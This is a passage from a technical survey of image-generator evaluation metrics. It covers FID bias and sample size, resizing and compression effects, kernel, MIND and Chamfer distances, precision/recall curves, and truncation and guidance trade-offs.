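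where $d_m$, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the fact that a small sample understates the standard deviation on average. For ten samples $d_m$ is about 0.973. A perfect generator, with $\sigma = 1$, then has an expected score of 0.155. A generator that varies too little, with $\sigma = 0.9$, has an expected score of 0.140, although its true distance is 0.01 and the perfect generator's is zero.

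The worse generator scores better because its samples vary less and so add less random error. This is probably also why Chen's shrunken features had a better FID.

Ten samples of one feature is far from normal practice, so Bińkowski and colleagues also built a larger example. They defined two "generators" directly in a space of 2,048 features, using normal distributions with the negative values set to zero, which resemble Inception features fairly well. The true distances were 1123.0 for the first and 1114.8 for the second, so the second was better. With 50,000 samples, the estimates were 1133.7 and 1136.2, and they ranked the first as better in all 100 trials. The estimates hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the measurement would only have increased confidence in the wrong ranking.

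The distances in this example are far larger than those of real generators, and the true gap is less than 1%. Still, the example shows that 50,000 samples may not be enough for a sound comparison, even though the estimate converges to the true value. Lucic and colleagues had argued that this convergence makes comparisons sound for large samples.

### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, worked out how the bias shrinks. The FID is a smooth function of averages over the $N$ generated images. Each average has a random error, and a smooth function responds to a small error with a term proportional to the error and a term proportional to its square. Over many repetitions the first term averages to zero. The second doesn't, and the mean squared error of an average is proportional to $1/N$. So

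$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N} ,$$

where $K$ depends on how the generator's features vary. When Chong and Forsyth plotted the FID against $1/N$ for several GANs, they got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Two GANs with identical architecture, trained separately, swapped places as $N$ changed. They concluded that no fixed number of images makes a comparison safe.

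The straight line also suggests the correction:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their features once.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at even steps from 5,000 to 50,000, and compute the FID of a random subset of each size.
3. Fit a straight line to these scores as a function of $1/N$.
4. Read off the value of the line at $1/N = 0$, which estimates the FID for infinitely many images.

No one can observe that last value directly, so Chong and Forsyth tested the method on a value they could check. From 50,000 images they predicted the FID at 100,000, and the predictions were accurate. The artificial example of Bińkowski and colleagues offers another check, because its true distances are known. A line through the scores at two sample sizes is enough to restore the right order:

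| | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with 50,000 samples | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| Estimate with 100,000 samples | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |
| Straight line extended to infinity | 1122.3 | 1116.6 |
| True distance | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |

Chong and Forsyth also took a GAN's input noise vectors from a Sobol sequence, whose points fill the space more evenly than random draws. This made the scores slightly more repeatable. For StyleGAN, which generates faces, the mean score stayed at 4.33 and the standard deviation over 50 measurements fell from 0.041 to 0.035.

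Extrapolation removes only the leading part of the bias, and Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no method can remove all of it for every distribution. When $n$ samples are drawn from a mixture of two distributions in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n$. The true FID of the mixture contains the mixture's standard deviation, which is the square root of a quadratic in $\alpha$ and in general not a polynomial, so the expected value can't equal the true FID for every $\alpha$.

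Newer corrections reduce the error further. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) compares estimators on seven ImageNet generators and three feature extractors. The true values are unknown, so it uses scores from 300,000 images as the standard, but in some settings even those were noticeably too high without a correction. In each case, one of the paper's two new estimators, FID-VALE or FID-RTD, had the lowest average error of the methods compared at 50,000 images.

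For closely related models, the bias may matter much less. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports FIDs at 25,000 and 50,000 images for two diffusion samplers, each run with four different step counts. Using the smaller sample raised the FID by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and didn't change the ranking of the eight settings. If the bias falls as $1/N$, a bias of about 0.66 remains at 50,000 images. A constant offset of that size is harmless within one study, but it is larger than many of the gaps between models in published tables.

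### A kernel distance without the bias

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed a different score that avoids the problem, the Kernel Inception distance (KID). It uses the same 2,048 features but doesn't fit a Gaussian. Instead, it measures the similarity of two feature vectors $x$ and $y$ with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2048}\,x\cdot y + 1\right)^3 .$$

The KID is the average similarity between two different generated images, plus the average similarity between two different real images, minus twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, so the KID is zero on average. Individual estimates can be slightly negative, which allows the errors to cancel. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while the FID was still large.

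Because its kernel is cubic, the KID compares skewness as well as mean and covariance. It still misses some differences, though fewer than the FID, because two sets that agree in all three get a KID of zero even if they differ in other ways.

The calculation compares every image with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues therefore averaged the KID over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images. The KID and the FID ranked eight GANs trained on bedroom photographs in the same order. Chong and Forsyth reported that few researchers had adopted the KID, probably because its estimates vary more from sample to sample. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of measures for generated radiology images, scores image quality with a kernel distance that uses a different kernel from the KID's.

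### Resizing and compression

Using more images reduces the bias in an FID estimate, but not the differences caused by how software prepares the images. Inception-v3 expects images of 299 × 299 pixels, so every FID calculation begins by resizing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that common programs do this in incompatible ways.

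When a 1024×1024 image is shrunk to 299×299, each new pixel replaces a patch of about twelve old ones. A correct method averages over the whole patch, as the Python image library PIL does. The resizing functions in the widely used PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of the FID used only the few nearest pixels, however large the patch. Skipping the other pixels causes aliasing, which makes fine detail such as hair noisy and jagged.

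Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on FFHQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs, and on faces generated by StyleGAN2. For the table's first two columns, they resized the reference images with PIL's bicubic method and varied the method only for the other set. For the last column, they resized both sets with the same method.

| Resizing method | Same real images, FID | Generated images, FID | Generated images, both sets resized alike, FID |
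|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel only | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column compares two copies of the same photographs, resized by different programs, and involves no generated images. The distance between these copies is larger than the distance between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones. Such a mismatch in resizing can easily occur when one group publishes the reference statistics and another computes the features of its own images with different software. Resizing both sets in the same way removes most of the discrepancy, but the aliased methods then give slightly better scores, perhaps because they destroy some of the detail in which real and generated faces differ.

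Resizing also matters before training, when researchers shrink a dataset to save computation. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels by several methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. They scored each model against the version it was trained on. The Fréchet distance was 6.21 with proper resizing and 4.82, a better score, with nearest-neighbor resizing, which damages the images. The damaged images may be easier to imitate because they hold less information.

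File formats have a similar effect. JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. When Parmar and colleagues saved real FFHQ faces at 256 pixels as JPEGs with PIL's default quality of 75, the FID between these files and the uncompressed originals was about 21, although the pictures looked the same. Faces generated by StyleGAN2 scored about 3. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed the FID by less than 0.01.

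Compressing generated images can improve their FID. The church photographs in LSUN, a common training set, were already JPEGs of quality 75 when researchers collected them, and StyleGAN2 doesn't fully reproduce the faint compression marks. Its generated churches had an FID of 4.00 as uncompressed files and 3.48 when saved as JPEGs of quality 87.

These choices can also change which model scores best. Parmar and colleagues found that switching from aliased to correct resizing sometimes changed the top-scoring model, both among competing methods and among checkpoints of one training run. They released a program, clean-fid, that resizes correctly and includes precomputed statistics for common datasets, and they recommended storing training images in lossless PNG format.

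### The reference set and the ImageNet convention

The FID measures the distance to a particular set of real images, so researchers also have to choose that set. Most use the training set, even though a generator that memorised its training images would then get an excellent score. Held-out test images seem the natural choice for that reason, but test sets are often small, and a small reference set adds sampling error.

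For ImageNet, researchers conventionally generate 50,000 images and compare them with the mean and covariance of the full training set, about 1.28 million photographs. They rarely compute these reference statistics themselves. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the usual protocol, using a file of statistics that Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol published in 2021 with their diffusion model ADM. Sharing the file removes differences in how laboratories prepare the real images, but not in how they prepare the generated ones. Even real ImageNet photographs from outside the training set don't score zero against these statistics.

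This protocol still leaves open how to choose the class labels. ImageNet generators usually take a label as input, and one can either draw 50,000 labels at random or generate exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) compared the two and found that equal numbers gave every tested method a better FID. The training set is nearly balanced, with exactly 1,300 photographs in 895 of the classes. Random labels give a typical class 50 images plus or minus about 7, and this unevenness worsens the FID. The effect is small, but the gaps between the best models are also small.

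More than one file of reference statistics is also in use. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) uses ADM's statistics to monitor training and those of a later model, JiT, for its final results, and warns that the monitoring score "is not the official FID". A monitoring score from one paper and a final score from another would therefore be distances to different reference statistics.

The content of the reference set can affect both the FID's value and how well it tracks sample quality. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, studied sets that differ in how closely their images cluster in feature space. The FID tended to improve with better samples when the set was concentrated, but could get worse despite better samples when the set was widely dispersed. An FID of 5 on a collection of faces therefore doesn't indicate the same quality as an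 FID of 5 on ImageNet.

### The Monge Inception distance

Generating 50,000 images takes a long time with a large model, especially if a team wants a score at many points during training. In May 2026 a group mostly at Google DeepMind proposed a replacement that needs far fewer. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, keep the Inception features but, like APEX, drop the Gaussian fit and average squared Wasserstein distances along many random lines. The Monge Inception distance (MIND) takes its name from Gaspard Monge, who posed the optimal transport problem in 1781. For $n$ images in each set, $M$ random lines and $d$ features, it is

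$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} W_2^2(\text{the two sets projected onto line } i) .$$

The factor $d$ is there because a random line captures, on average, only $1/d$ of a squared distance in $d$ dimensions. The factor 3 is empirical and brings the values close to FIDs on 64 × 64 ImageNet images. Between 100 and 1,000 lines are enough.

Berthet and colleagues claim that MIND with 5,000 images can replace the FID with 50,000. They also found that MIND is more than a hundred times faster to compute and uses about a tenth of the memory. These figures exclude the time to generate the images, so with a slow generator, MIND speeds up evaluation mainly by needing fewer images.

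They ran four tests of the metric itself, mostly with a diffusion model trained on the small ImageNet images:

- **Real against generated.** A metric fails if two sets of real images come out farther apart than a real and a generated set. MIND separated them reliably from about 5,000 images, while the FID needed more than 10,000.
- **Order of training.** The metric had to put five checkpoints of one training run in the right order. MIND did well, but so did a kernel distance related to the KID and a version of the FID computed along random lines.
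- **Small disturbances.** The metric had to rank levels of light blur, faint squares, or an admixture of 1% to 10% celebrity faces. With 5,000 images or more, MIND matched the kernel distance, and the FID was worse on all three.
- **Deliberate cheating.** Starting from 4,096 copies of one picture, Berthet and colleagues changed the pixels imperceptibly so that the features moved towards the mean and covariance of real data. The FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, the kernel distance to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%.

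The case against the FID at small sample sizes is strong, but the case for MIND over a kernel distance is narrower. MIND and the kernel distance ordered checkpoints and disturbances about equally well, so MIND's advantages are its speed, low memory use and greater resistance to cheating. That resistance is only partial, since cheating still cut MIND's score by more than two thirds without making the pictures more varied. Like the FID, MIND can't be negative, so chance differences push it upwards and its values are comparable only at equal sample sizes. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of model on one dataset.

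### What a paper must state

For a reader to compare an FID with one from another paper, both papers need to give these settings:

- **Feature extractor and software:** the network, the layer and the program, with its version.
- **Generated images:** how many, and whether the score includes a correction for sample size.
- **Reference set:** the dataset, the split, the number of images and, where the paper uses published statistics, the exact file.
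- **Image preparation:** cropping, the resizing method and the file format, both for the training data and for the evaluation.
- **Labels:** equal numbers per class or random draws.
- **Generation settings:** the number of sampling steps, and any truncation or guidance.
- **Selection and repetition:** how many training runs and checkpoints the authors tried, how they chose among them, and how many random seeds the score averages over. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample*, for example, evaluates one checkpoint twice with three seeds each and averages all six results.

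## Truncated image generators and the bias towards recall

Truncation lets the user of a finished generator trade variety for quality without retraining it. StyleGAN, for example, first turns its random noise into an intermediate vector $w$, which then controls the face. Truncation pulls every such vector towards the average vector $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w-\bar w) .$$

At $\psi = 1$ truncation has no effect, and at $\psi = 0$ every output is essentially the same average face. Values in between give cleaner but less varied faces.

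Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, noticed that researchers optimised their generators for the FID but almost always showed pictures from a truncated version, which often had a worse FID. This preference suggests that the FID may put too much weight on variety. The suspected recall bias is a tendency to penalise missing variety more than poor samples, and examining it requires measuring quality and variety separately.

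### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

Precision is the share of generated samples that look like real ones, and recall is the share of the real distribution that the model can produce. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate both from feature vectors:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each, and turn each image into a vector with the VGG-16 classifier.
2. For each real vector, find its third-nearest neighbour among the other real vectors, and draw a ball around the vector that just reaches that neighbour.
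3. Treat all these balls together as the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated vectors inside at least one ball.
4. Draw balls around the generated vectors in the same way. Recall is the share of real vectors inside at least one of those.

Suppose there is only one feature, and each ball extends from its centre to the nearest neighbour. Let the real values be 0, 1 and 3, and the generated values 1.5, 4.5 and 9. The real balls are the intervals from −1 to 1, from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 5. They contain 1.5 and 4.5 but not 9, so precision is 2/3. The generated values are farther apart, so their balls are larger. The one around 1.5 extends from −1.5 to 4.5 and contains all three real values, so recall is 1.

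If the number of neighbours, $k$, is too small, the balls leave gaps in the region, and if it is too large, they extend past its edges. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose $k = 3$ after trials with several datasets and GANs. They also checked the method on artificial two-dimensional data, where the real data covered five clusters and the generated data covered between one and ten. When the generated data missed some of the real clusters, precision was 1 and recall equalled the share of clusters covered. When it included extra clusters, recall was 1 and precision fell by the right amount.

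### The truncation experiments

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of StyleGAN, trained on the FFHQ face photographs, that differed in truncation and training time.

| Version | Generated faces | Precision and recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heavily truncated: good faces, much alike in colour, pose and background | High precision, low recall | 91.7 |
| B | More varied, slightly less good | Lower precision, higher recall | 16.9 |
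| C | More varied again, with hats and sunglasses; some faces distorted | Lower precision again, higher recall again | 4.5 |
| D | Still varied, but nearly all of poor quality | Much lower precision, recall preserved | 16.7 |

Version C, which StyleGAN's developers had tuned for the FID, has by far the best score despite its visible faults. B and D have almost the same FID, although B produces good faces with somewhat less variety and nearly every face from D is broken. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could not think of an application for which D would be preferable.

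They then varied $\psi$ on a single StyleGAN. As truncation increased, precision rose and recall fell, reaching zero at $\psi = 0$. Replacing VGG-16 with Inception-v3 gave much the same curves, so the choice of network doesn't seem to explain the conflict with the FID.

When StyleGAN's training was changed, the FID mostly improved if recall rose and worsened if recall fell. The standard configuration had an FID of 4.43. Removing a layer meant to increase variety raised precision, lowered recall and worsened the FID to 8.58, and weakening a regularisation term as well raised it to 10.34. Switching off one of the network's normalisation steps raised recall and improved the FID to 4.16. The exception was randomly shifting the discriminator's input images, which raised precision at the expense of recall but improved the FID slightly, to 4.27. The FID of a StyleGAN often swings by up to 14% between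 consecutive checkpoints, so the differences among 4.43, 4.27 and 4.16 are weak evidence, but the rises to 8.58 and 10.34 are much too large to be explained by such swings.

Results from BigGAN, which generates images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, provided evidence against a bias towards recall. For lemons and broccoli, BigGAN had very low recall, meaning it missed much of the variety in the photographs, but its FIDs were fairly good, at 46.4 and 40.2. Trumpets and park benches had higher recall and lower precision, with FIDs of 100.4 and 80.3. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain that a class with little variety can have a low FID even when the generator misses much of that variety. With only about 1,300 images per class, sampling error inflates all of these scores. The reference sets also differ, so comparisons between classes are rough.

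Recall does not measure how often a generator produces each kind of image, and a test of seven ways to truncate StyleGAN showed this weakness. One method replaced a random subset of the vectors $w$ with their average. The generator then produced the average face far too often, but it could still produce everything else. Precision rose, and recall did not fall. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues plotted precision against the FID instead of recall, this method looked much worse, because the FID also depends on how often each kind of face appears. A method that only moves the most extreme vectors inwards came out best. Their own inspection of the images agreed with these results.

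Later papers cite this study for the claim that the FID may favour recall, and its evidence supports only that cautious wording. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues wrote that relying on the FID alone "may inadvertently favor a particular tradeoff between precision and recall". They showed that, for one face generator, the version with the lowest FID had more variety and more faulty images than a person would probably choose. The FID was still sensitive to quality, since D scored 12 points worse than C mainly because its faces were worse. They did not show that the same preference holds for other data or other feature extractors. Calling the preference a bias also requires a view of how much variety is worth a given loss of quality, and theirs was a judgement about B and D.

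### The same score in both directions

The FD is symmetric, so swapping the real and generated sets doesn't change it, but the swap exchanges precision and recall. If the real data contain dogs and cats and the generator makes only dogs, recall is low. Swapping the sets gives a generator that makes both when the real data contain only dogs, so precision is low instead, but the FD is the same.

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, tested this with real images. They used five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the reference set, and built "generated" sets from other real images, covering from one to all ten classes. The FID fell as they added classes until the set contained all five reference classes, and then rose as they added the others. A set missing one reference class had a similar FID to a set with one extra class.

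The formula therefore contains no preference for recall over precision as such. A preference can still arise from the sizes of the errors that generators typically make, as a calculation with a single feature shows. Let half the real values come from a normal distribution centred at −3 and half from one centred at +3, each with variance 1. Together they have mean 0 and variance 1 + 9 = 10. Two models make different mistakes:

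- **One mode dropped.** The model samples the mode at +3 perfectly and never produces the other. Its mean is 3 and its variance 1, so the FD is 3² + (√10 − 1)² ≈ 13.68.
- **Both modes blurred.** The model covers both modes, but each has variance 4 instead of 1. Its mean is 0 and its variance 4 + 9 = 13, so the FD is (√13 − √10)² ≈ 0.20.

The model with poor samples scores far better than the model with missing variety. If the modes move to −0.5 and +0.5 and nothing else changes, the order reverses:

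| Centres of the two modes | One mode dropped, FD | Both modes blurred, FD |
|---|---|---|
| −3 and +3 | 13.68 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

The blur adds 3 to the variance in both rows. This raises the standard deviation from 1.12 to 2.06 when the modes are close, but only from 3.16 to 3.61 when they are distant, because the variance is already large. The FD depends on the difference between standard deviations, so the same blur increases it less when the modes are farther apart, whereas dropping a mode increases it more.

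The two models tie when the centres are at about ±0.82. At that distance the modes overlap so much that their combined distribution has a single peak, since two equal normal distributions of variance 1 show separate peaks only when their centres are more than 2 apart. So for this amount of blur, the model that drops a mode scores worse whenever the feature visibly separates the two kinds of image. Heavier blur can change that, but with modes at ±3, each mode's standard deviation would have to rise from 1 to about 6.2 before the blurred model scored as badly.

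Whether the FD has a recall bias therefore depends on how far apart the extractor places the modes compared with how far it places poor samples from good ones. An extractor that places men and women far apart but barely separates normal ears from distorted ones will produce this bias. The low-variety classes in the BigGAN experiment resemble the lower row of the table. Lemons, for example, lie close together in feature space, so missing some of them raises the FD only slightly.

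Small errors in many features can also add up to a large FD. Suppose that each of 2,048 uncorrelated features has a standard deviation of 0.10 on real images and 0.15 on generated ones, with the same mean on both. Each feature contributes (0.15 − 0.10)² = 0.0025 to the FD, but together they contribute 5.12, which is more than the FID of version C above. Poor samples that are slightly too spread out in every direction can therefore increase the FD more than a dropped mode does.

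Differences between modes add up across features in the same way. Suppose two equally common kinds of image differ from the overall average by ±0.0364 in each of the 2,048 features, while images of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. No single feature separates the two kinds, but over all the features each kind's centre lies about 1.65 from the overall average. A generator that drops one kind has an FD of about 5.12, the same as the excess spread produced. Examining a few features individually is therefore not enough to predict which error will raise the FD more.

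*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence on missing variety. It scores sets of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs, deliberately flawed only in which photographs they include.

| Set of 50,000 real photographs | FID | Nearest-neighbour recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes, equally common | 0.76 | 0.711 |
| 500 classes | 7.80 | 0.558 |
| 250 classes | 17.66 | 0.454 |
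| 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.362 |
| All classes, but 100 of them make up half the set | 7.72 | 0.712 |
| All classes, but 100 of them make up 90% of the set | 26.64 | 0.740 |
| 10,000 photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.000 |

The FID is worse in every row below the first, including the rows where every class is present but in the wrong proportion. Giving half the set to 100 classes raises the FID as much as leaving out 500 classes. Recall improves slightly when the proportions are wrong. It falls to zero in the last row, but this is an artefact of the duplicates. With five copies of each photograph, the third-nearest neighbour is an identical copy, so every ball shrinks to a point.

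### Precision and recall as a curve

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed a way to separate quality from coverage a year before the nearest-neighbour method. Their example was two GANs, each with an FID of 49, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One drew clear digits but only some of the ten, and the other drew all ten badly. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on images from the first GAN and 88.6% on those from the second. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a model that makes sharp pictures of men only might score the same as one that makes blurry pictures of men and women.

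Sajjadi and colleagues describe a model by a curve instead of two numbers. A generated distribution $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if some third distribution makes up a share $\alpha$ of $Q$ and a share $\beta$ of the real distribution $P$. To compute the curve, they pool the Inception features of real and generated images, sort them into 20 clusters, and record the share of each set in each cluster $c$. Every positive number $\lambda$ then gives one point of the curve:

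$$\alpha = \sum_{c} \min\left(\lambda P(c),\, Q(c)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda} .$$

Suppose real images come in two equally common kinds, and a generator produces both kinds correctly but gives 90% of its output to one of them. At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall are both 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Other values of $\lambda$ give precision 1 at recall 0.56, and precision 0.2 at recall 1. The highest precision and the highest recall on the curve are both 1, as they would be for a perfect generator, and the imbalance shows only between these extremes. Nearest-neighbour precision and recall estimate just those two highest values, which is why they did not detect the wrong proportions in the ImageNet test.

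When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied this method to their four versions of StyleGAN, the heavily truncated version A got the lowest precision, although it had the best faces, and the other three got nearly perfect precision. They suspected that truncation packs many generated images into a small region, forming clusters that contain no real images.

Simon and colleagues removed the need for clusters by proving that each point on the curve is a weighted sum of the two error rates of the best possible classifier for telling real images from generated ones. One can therefore train a classifier and compute the curve from its error rates. An imperfect classifier makes more errors than the best possible one, so the resulting precision and recall are both too high.

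### The 2025 reanalysis

Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, argue that the two end values of the curve are poor targets. Any two normal distributions overlap everywhere to some degree, so precision and recall, defined as these end values, are both exactly 1 however far apart the centres are. The values also depend entirely on the thin tails of the distributions, where a finite sample has almost no points.

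In practice the nearest-neighbour method often errs in the opposite direction. Sykes and colleagues generated two sets of 40,000 landscapes with the same diffusion model, prompt and settings. Precision and recall should both have been 1, but the method gave 0.73 and 0.74. Vashist and colleagues compared two sets of 10,000 real ImageNet photographs, using only the nearest neighbour, and got 0.51 and 0.52. A precision of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the generated images look wrong. Interpreting a score requires a comparison with a second set of real images.

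Sykes and colleagues also repeated the truncation experiment with StyleGAN2, the successor of StyleGAN. As $\psi$ approaches 0, the generator makes one face over and over. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expected precision to be close to 1 there because that face looks real. Sykes and colleagues think it should be 0 because a single image accounts for none of the real distribution's probability. Precision fell to 0 with two of the alternatives they tested, but not with the nearest-neighbour method.

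This is a disagreement about what precision should mean. The definition that gives 1 is useful for predicting whether the next picture will look convincing, while the one that gives 0 is useful for measuring how much of the generator's output matches the real distribution, including its proportions. The cluster method's low precision for version A was an error under the first definition but arguably not under the second.

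Sykes and colleagues recommend estimating the whole curve with simple classifiers based on nearest neighbours and setting aside some images for testing, though no method was best in all their experiments. The 2019 nearest-neighbour method, extended to a full curve, did best when the true overlap was close to zero, probably because it tends to underestimate the overlap. For the same reason, it did worst when they compared a distribution with itself.

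### Density and coverage

In 2020 Naeem, Oh and colleagues proposed two replacements, density and coverage, which use only the balls around the real images. Density is the average number of these balls that a generated image falls in, divided by $k$. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image.

In the earlier example with one feature, the generated value 1.5 lies in two real balls, 4.5 in one and 9 in none, so density is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. Two of the three real balls contain a generated value, so coverage is 2/3, whereas recall was 1. The large balls around scattered generated values no longer affect the result. Density also depends less on a single isolated real image, because its large ball adds only one to the count. Density can exceed 1 because it isn't a share. In the landscape test of Sykes and colleagues, coverage was 0.97, much closer to the correct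 value.

Vashist and colleagues constructed a case in which all these measures fail. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon with radius 1. The generated set is the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, with radius 1.118 and turned by 36 degrees, plus a point in the centre. The two sets share no points, yet with $k = 1$, precision, recall and coverage are all 1, and density is 2.5. The ball around each real point has a radius of 1.18, so all five balls contain the centre, where there is no real point, and they reach well beyond the pentagon's edges. The FD is zero because the two sets have the same mean and sample covariance.

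Vashist and colleagues found an insensitivity in photographs similar to that in the example of eleven points in a plane. They took 5,000 images from LAION-5B, a large collection from the web, compressed each one with the image encoder of Stable Diffusion, added noise to the compressed version and decoded it. The damage was easy to see at the strongest noise level, but precision and recall, computed on DINOv2 features, stayed at 1.00 throughout, and density fell only from 1.21 to 1.18. This is an unusually hard test for ball-based measures, because every damaged image remains close to its own original in the reference set, whereas a generator's failures have no such original. On ImageNet photographs with Inception features, the measures changed somewhat more: precision fell to 0.96 and density from 1.13 to 0.93.

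### The Chamfer distance

In November 2026 Vashist and colleagues proposed to drop the balls and report the distances themselves. They borrowed the Chamfer distance from three-dimensional computer vision, where it compares clouds of points, and kept its two directions apart:

- **Chamfer-Fidelity** is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real image.
- **Chamfer-Coverage** is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated image.

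Lower scores are better for both, and one can average over several nearest images instead of using only the nearest. For the generated values 1.5, 4.5 and 9 and the real values 0, 1 and 3, the fidelity distances are 0.5, 1.5 and 6, averaging 2.67. The coverage distances are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, averaging 1.17. The stray value at 9 now counts in proportion to its distance, and one can trace the poor fidelity score back to it. The scores for the two pentagons are 0.72 and 0.66 instead of a perfect zero.

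On the damaged LAION images, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.38 at the weakest noise level to 34.96 at the strongest. In the ImageNet selection tests, Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 10.09 to 12.99 with only 100 classes left, to 11.14 with 90% of the set in 100 classes, and to 10.53 with five copies of each photograph. Chamfer-Fidelity hardly changed, which is correct, since all the images were real. It also depends less on $k$ than precision does. Raising $k$ from 1 to 3 increased one generator's precision from 0.52 to 0.78, but its Chamfer-Fidelity only from 10.50 to 11.04.

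Even real photographs don't score zero. Two sets of 10,000 real ImageNet photographs are about 10.6 apart in both directions on Inception features. The generator with the Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50, a one-step model called iMF-XL/2, was therefore slightly closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs were. A new random draw could produce a difference that small, so the score doesn't separate this model's images from real ones. A truncated generator could plausibly score better than real photographs, because typical images have close neighbours. DINOv2 features leave more room for models to improve. The average real photograph was 26.8 from the nearest of 50,000 others, while no model in the benchmark had a coverage score below 28.6, even with 100,000 images.

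Chamfer-Coverage also depends on the number of images. When the compared set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 real photographs, it fell from 10.57 to 9.56, while recall stayed at about 0.5. Vashist and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a denser set leaves smaller gaps. But it is a drawback when comparing models, as is already known for the FID, which fell from 4.13 to 0.85 in the same test, almost exactly in inverse proportion to the number of images. Both scores are therefore comparable only between sets of equal size.

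The benchmark covers more than 20 ImageNet generators and variants, with 100,000 images from each. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, have similar FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but DiT-XL/2 is far better in both Chamfer-Fidelity (58.0 against 76.2) and Chamfer-Coverage (53.9 against 62.6), so a trade-off between quality and variety does not explain the near tie in FID. Much of the disagreement comes from the features, because the FID uses Inception and the benchmark's Chamfer scores use DINOv2. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance also clearly separates the two models, at 318 for StyleGAN-XL and 109 for DiT-XL/2.

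Changing the features doesn't remove every disagreement. Priming-L, another one-step generator, has a better Fréchet distance than DiT-XL/2 on DINOv2 features (88 against 109) but is slightly worse in both Chamfer scores. All these scores use the same features, so the disagreement must come from what each formula measures.

One pair of models in the benchmark is evidence against a recall bias. BigGAN has a better FID than the one-step version of a model called IMM (6.67 against 8.11), although its images are much less varied, with a recall of 0.06 against 0.38 and a Chamfer-Coverage of 70.7 against 60.0. The two models are close in quality, with BigGAN slightly ahead in precision and slightly behind in Chamfer-Fidelity. Computing the same Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features instead of Inception features reverses the order, with 743 for BigGAN and 384 for IMM.

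## Guidance and sampling steps in diffusion models

Guidance in diffusion models has a trade-off similar to that of truncation. The factor $\gamma$ in the guidance formula, called the guidance scale, sets how far each denoising step goes past the update computed with the prompt. At $\gamma = 1$ the sampler follows that update, and larger values usually give clearer but less varied images.

An earlier form of guidance used the gradients of a separate image classifier to steer the sampler. Guided images did well on the FID and the Inception score, but both rely on a classifier, so guidance might have improved them only by fooling a classifier. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) removed the classifier and trained a single network to work both with and without a label by withholding the label from a random share of the training images. They generated 50,000 ImageNet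 images at each of many guidance scales.

| Guidance scale $\gamma$ | 64-pixel images, FID | 64-pixel images, Inception score | 128-pixel images, FID | 128-pixel images, Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

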